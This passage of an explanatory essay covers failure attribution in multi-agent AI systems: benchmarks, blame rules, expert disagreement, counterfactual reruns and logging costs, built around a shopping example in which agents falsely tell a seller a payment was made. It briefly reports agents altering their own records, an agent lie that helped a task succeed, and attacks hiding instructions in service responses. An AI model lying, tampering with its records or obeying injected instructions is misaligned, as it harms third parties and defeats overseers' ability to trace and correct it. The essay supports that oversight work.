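Both papers used GPT-4o for these results, so the gain came mainly from the method. Liao and colleagues first have the model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then works backwards from the failure to separate the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges which correction would have prevented the failure. When the researchers removed the part that follows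 errors from step to step, accuracy at identifying the faulty step in the hand-built system fell to 1.7%.

The hand-built group has only 58 logs, so the method's lead over the previous best is about two logs. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models might do better.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause without having to judge it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution on those is nearly solved. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that make the labels easier to predict, so high scores can be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step in the log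 as the main distortion in tests of this kind.

Better logs help too. The original benchmark recorded what agents wrote but not what they had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. They collected 220 failures with logs that include the agents' inputs and settings. Given these logs and the correct answer to the task, the model found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

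### Failed tasks and harmful actions

These benchmarks don't measure what Tom needs, because they start with a failed task, and a harmful action may help a task succeed. The lie, for example, got Maria the camera she asked for. An investigator would have to ask whether someone was harmed, rather than whether the task failed, and then decide what the agents should have done instead, which is harder than checking an answer to a factual question.

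The benchmarks also mostly involve honest mistakes recorded in one complete log. An investigator may have to combine records from several companies, and some agents may have altered their own records, as happened in the Hugging Face case, where a group of agents had worked together. Good benchmark results therefore show that a method can help with debugging, but not that it is reliable enough to assign blame for harm.

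### The last agent to act

The agent whose action directly harmed someone is usually the easiest to find, but it may only have repeated another agent's mistake. Suppose Maria's shopping service uses three agents:

1. The *reader* checks Maria's bank page, which lists the €400 transfer as "scheduled". It writes, "Payment made. Tell the seller."
2. The *coordinator* forwards this instruction.
3. The *messenger* writes to Tom, "I have paid the €400."

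In the log, the messenger acted last, and it was the only agent Tom dealt with. But it just repeated what the coordinator had told it, and the error began with the reader agent. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example from a real log. A program correctly named the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, but one agent misread the result, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

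Finding the first mistake doesn't settle who is responsible, however. Tom would have kept his camera if the reader had read the page correctly, the coordinator had checked the payment, or the messenger had asked for proof. Zhang and colleagues would choose the reader because its error came first. Chen and colleagues don't treat an error as decisive if a later agent was supposed to catch it, so they would choose the coordinator if its job included checking payments. If the agents belonged to different companies, the choice of rule would determine which company was blamed, even with the same log.

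Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked the steps that caused 289 runs to go wrong. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. The paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer often mark reasonable answers as wrong, and that models are better at this work than their scores suggest. A court has to decide who pays, so it can't handle such disagreement the way an engineer can, by fixing every step that an expert marked.

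### Testing a cause by running it again

Most of these methods have a model read the finished log and estimate whether a correction would have changed the outcome, without testing it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

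A set of security tests illustrates how attack counts can mislead. Attackers hid instructions in material that agents read, and in 84.9% of the successful attacks, the instructions arrived in a response from an online service. But the test designers had put the instructions there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the 84.9% figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the system to a point before the harm, change one thing the agent sees, and let the system continue. In the camera example, investigators could change the reader's note to "Payment scheduled" and see whether the messenger still told Tom that it had paid.

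Reruns can also fail to reproduce what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched. The test used a fixed script instead of an AI model, and the differences never changed the final score, so it doesn't show how often reruns would mislead an investigator. An exact rerun may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers.

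### What fuller logs would expose

An investigator has to see what the reader saw to find out whether it misread the bank page or the page was wrong. The service would therefore have to keep a copy of Maria's bank page, Tom's messages and anything else the agents read. A rerun requires more data, because the investigator has to restore the whole system as it was. The service would have to collect all this from every customer before anyone complained.

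Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether the coordinator should have checked the payment. That depends on what its owner had promised or what the law requires. Companies can settle some of these duties beforehand, which takes less work than reconstructing them from logs and reveals nothing about Maria.

The rules on who pays will also affect how much companies record. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop expected that platforms liable for agents' actions would demand strict identification and detailed data about what the agents do. A rule meant to protect people like Tom could therefore increase monitoring of everyone who uses an agent.

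Investigators may not need to examine everything they keep. Guo and colleagues select the points where one agent probably relied on another's information, and check whether it used that information correctly. On three groups of logs, this worked at least as well as checking every possible handoff, with 13% to 23% as many checks. Their method still needs the whole log to choose those points, so someone still has to store all of it.

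If all three agents worked for one shopping service, Tom would not need any of this. He could make his claim against whoever is legally responsible for the service's agents, and the service could find the faulty one itself. If the agents belonged to three companies, each company would have a reason to blame the others, and outsiders might have to read Maria's bank records to settle the dispute.
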